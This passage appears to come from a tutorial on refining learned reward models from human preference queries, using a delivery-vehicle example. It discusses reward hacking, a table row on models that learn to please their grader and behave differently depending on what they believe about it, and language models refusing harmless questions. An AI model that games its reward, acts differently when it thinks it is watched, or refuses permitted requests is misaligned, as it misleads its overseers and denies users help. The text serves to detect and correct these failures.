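### What to check between rounds of questions

The easiest first check is to sort the trained policy's trajectories by predicted reward and watch the highest-scoring ones. For the delivery vehicle, the top trajectories all cross the square. This check finds common, visible errors, but not rare crashes or a cyclist who is already out of view.

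A second, separately fitted reward model can do some of this checking. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes language models that refused to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a second one penalised them. However, two reward models can share an error, especially if they learned from similar answers.

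The next step is to ask about pairs from the current policy. Suppose the designer thinks the penalty for a crossing is equally likely to be 0 or 5 points, and asks people to compare a trip across the square with one on the cautious route. People should choose the cautious trip 31% of the time if the penalty is 0, and 98.5% of the time if it is 5. Each answer in favour of the cautious trip therefore multiplies the odds of the higher penalty by 3.2, and three such answers raise them to 32 to 1. With random pairs from the original pool, the designer would need about 750 questions to get three that involve a crossing.

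Theory also supports this advice. The earlier bound for stored trajectories got worse when they covered the best policy poorly, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that in the worst case no method can avoid this if all its pairs come from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total movement d into k rounds, with new answers before each, adds βd ln k to the true score. By that formula, going from 10 rounds to 100 adds only as much as going from 1 to 10. They didn't test the formula, and it assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

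Repeated querying can also fail. Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds of querying, each with ten new trajectories from the latest policy. The reward models still predicted test answers well, but the policies remained poor.

If new answers are too expensive, the designer can reuse the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) refits the reward model, giving more weight to old answers about responses that the current policy has become more likely to produce. This improved results in summarisation and chat. Reweighting can't help with behaviour that none of the old answers cover.

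Disagreement between reward models is more useful when the designer measures it on the current policy's behaviour instead of the original pool. But if none of the models has a penalty for crossing the square, they will all still give the shortcut a high reward, so measuring disagreement will not reveal the error.

A check that takes more compute is to freeze the reward model and train a new policy on it from scratch. A reward model that learns alongside a policy only has to be accurate about what that policy does during training, and a new policy may behave differently. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found learned rewards that could not train a new policy, a problem researchers miss if they look only at the original policy. Its severity depended on the design of the reward model and the mix of trajectories.

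*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports better results. New policies trained on its repaired rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulated traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. In the insulin task, though, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. So a designer who plans a longer training run should make the test run equally long. Even then, the designer may end up tuning the reward to one learning algorithm, as Muslimani and colleagues warn.

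The designer can also limit how far the policy moves from a reference policy. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues recommend limiting changes in the situations the agent visits, not just in the actions it chooses. For example, a vehicle that turns differently at one junction changes a single action but spends the rest of the trip on another road. They prove that their penalty, based on chi-squared divergence, guarantees an improvement in true reward under certain conditions. It also worked better than penalties on actions in all their test environments.

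*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the weight of this penalty as s√(1 − r²), where s is the standard deviation of the learned reward and r is its correlation with the true reward under the reference policy. The weight is 0.87s when r is 0.5 and 0.44s when r is 0.9. The designer has to estimate r because the true reward is unknown.

Limiting how far an agent can depart from a reference behaviour restricts the damage from a bad reward but doesn't correct the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a divergence penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early. When Tien and colleagues added one, the agent exploited the penalty as well and did even worse. A strict limit also prevents good changes, so a vehicle that has to stay close to a poor driver's behaviour will keep driving poorly.

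### From a warning sign to the next question

The checks are most useful if they lead to a specific question. One common sign of a faulty reward is that behaviour often reaches some limit. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model for legal reasoning trained on a reward for surface features, mainly length, and many of its answers reached the maximum length. A designer who sees this should ask about pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

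| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward rises while a second reward model's score falls | The policy has left the region that the answers cover | Compare the current policy's behaviour with that of an earlier version |
| Answers reach the maximum length, or an arm spins at full speed | The reward model uses length or speed as a stand-in for quality | Compare a short good answer with a long bad one, or a slow success with a fast failure |
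| The model refuses harmless requests | In the training pairs, refusing was usually right | Compare a refusal with a helpful reply to a harmless request |
| Accuracy is high but the robot moves the spoon behind the patient's head | A feature went along with success in the pool | Compare pairs that separate the two, such as a spoon at the mouth and one behind the head |
| A new policy trained from scratch fails | The reward model is right only about the first policy's behaviour | Ask about the new policy's behaviour, including its early attempts |
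| Reward models fit the answers equally well but lead to different policies | The answers leave an important weight open | Ask for the trade-off that separates them, such as a collision against a delay |
| Annotators agree with each other but the reward model can't predict them | The model lacks a feature that people are judging | Ask annotators what they noticed, and add it as an input |
| Behaviour changes with what the model believes about its grader | The model has learned to please the grader | More comparisons won't settle this; test the model under different beliefs |

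These are only likely causes. A new policy can also fail because of an unlucky training run, for example, so it is worth training more than one.

### When to stop asking

The simplest reason to stop asking questions is that another answer would not be worth the effort of getting it. In the example with four possible collision penalties, the best question saved 0.17 points per trip. Over 10,000 trips that is 1,700 points, the value of 170 deliveries, so asking that question would be worth a lot of annotators' time.

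Later answers usually improve the result less than earlier ones. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) proves that in the worst case, regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of answers, even when an algorithm adapts its questions to earlier answers. At that rate, if 1,000 answers leave a regret of 0.2 points, halving it takes another 3,000 answers, and halving it again takes another 12,000.

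A designer can stop asking questions much sooner if the remaining doubt about the reward wouldn't change the policy. To check this, the designer can take several reward models that fit the answers about equally well, train a policy on each, and score every policy under all the other models. Suppose two models of the delivery vehicle have collision weights of −40 and −600. The first leads to the fast route, which scores 4.48 points less than the cautious route under the second model. That difference matters, so the designer should ask a question that separates the two models. Once only −600 and −2,500 remain, both models lead to the cautious route, and the designer can stop asking about collisions.

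This test covers only the uncertainty that the models represent, so it makes sense to keep monitoring the final policy's behaviour after the last planned question.

The designer should also stop asking questions, at least for a while, when more answers can't correct the error. Suppose the vehicle's reward model receives only deliveries, collisions and minutes. The model represents a trip across the square only as a 22-minute delivery, and people prefer a 30-minute delivery 98.5% of the time. From these answers alone, it would learn that each extra minute adds about half a point.

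Other answers contradict this, because people choose the completed fast trip over the completed cautious one 73% of the time. If each question makes up half of the data, the best fit is about +0.04 points per minute. The model then predicts 58% for the first question and 40% for the second, and both predictions are wrong. Because the fitted reward per minute is positive, the vehicle also earns points by driving in circles. Collecting more answers to these two questions would give the same result.

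Tien and colleagues' scratching task shows that a feature can be missing in practice even when the reward model has the data to compute it. The model received every measurement that determines whether the robot has scratched the itch, but larger networks and more comparisons didn't produce a policy that could scratch it. When the researchers added an input for whether the robot had scratched, performance rose sharply. For the vehicle, the missing input is the number of times it crosses the square. With that included, weights of −0.1 per minute and −5 per crossing fit both sets of answers.
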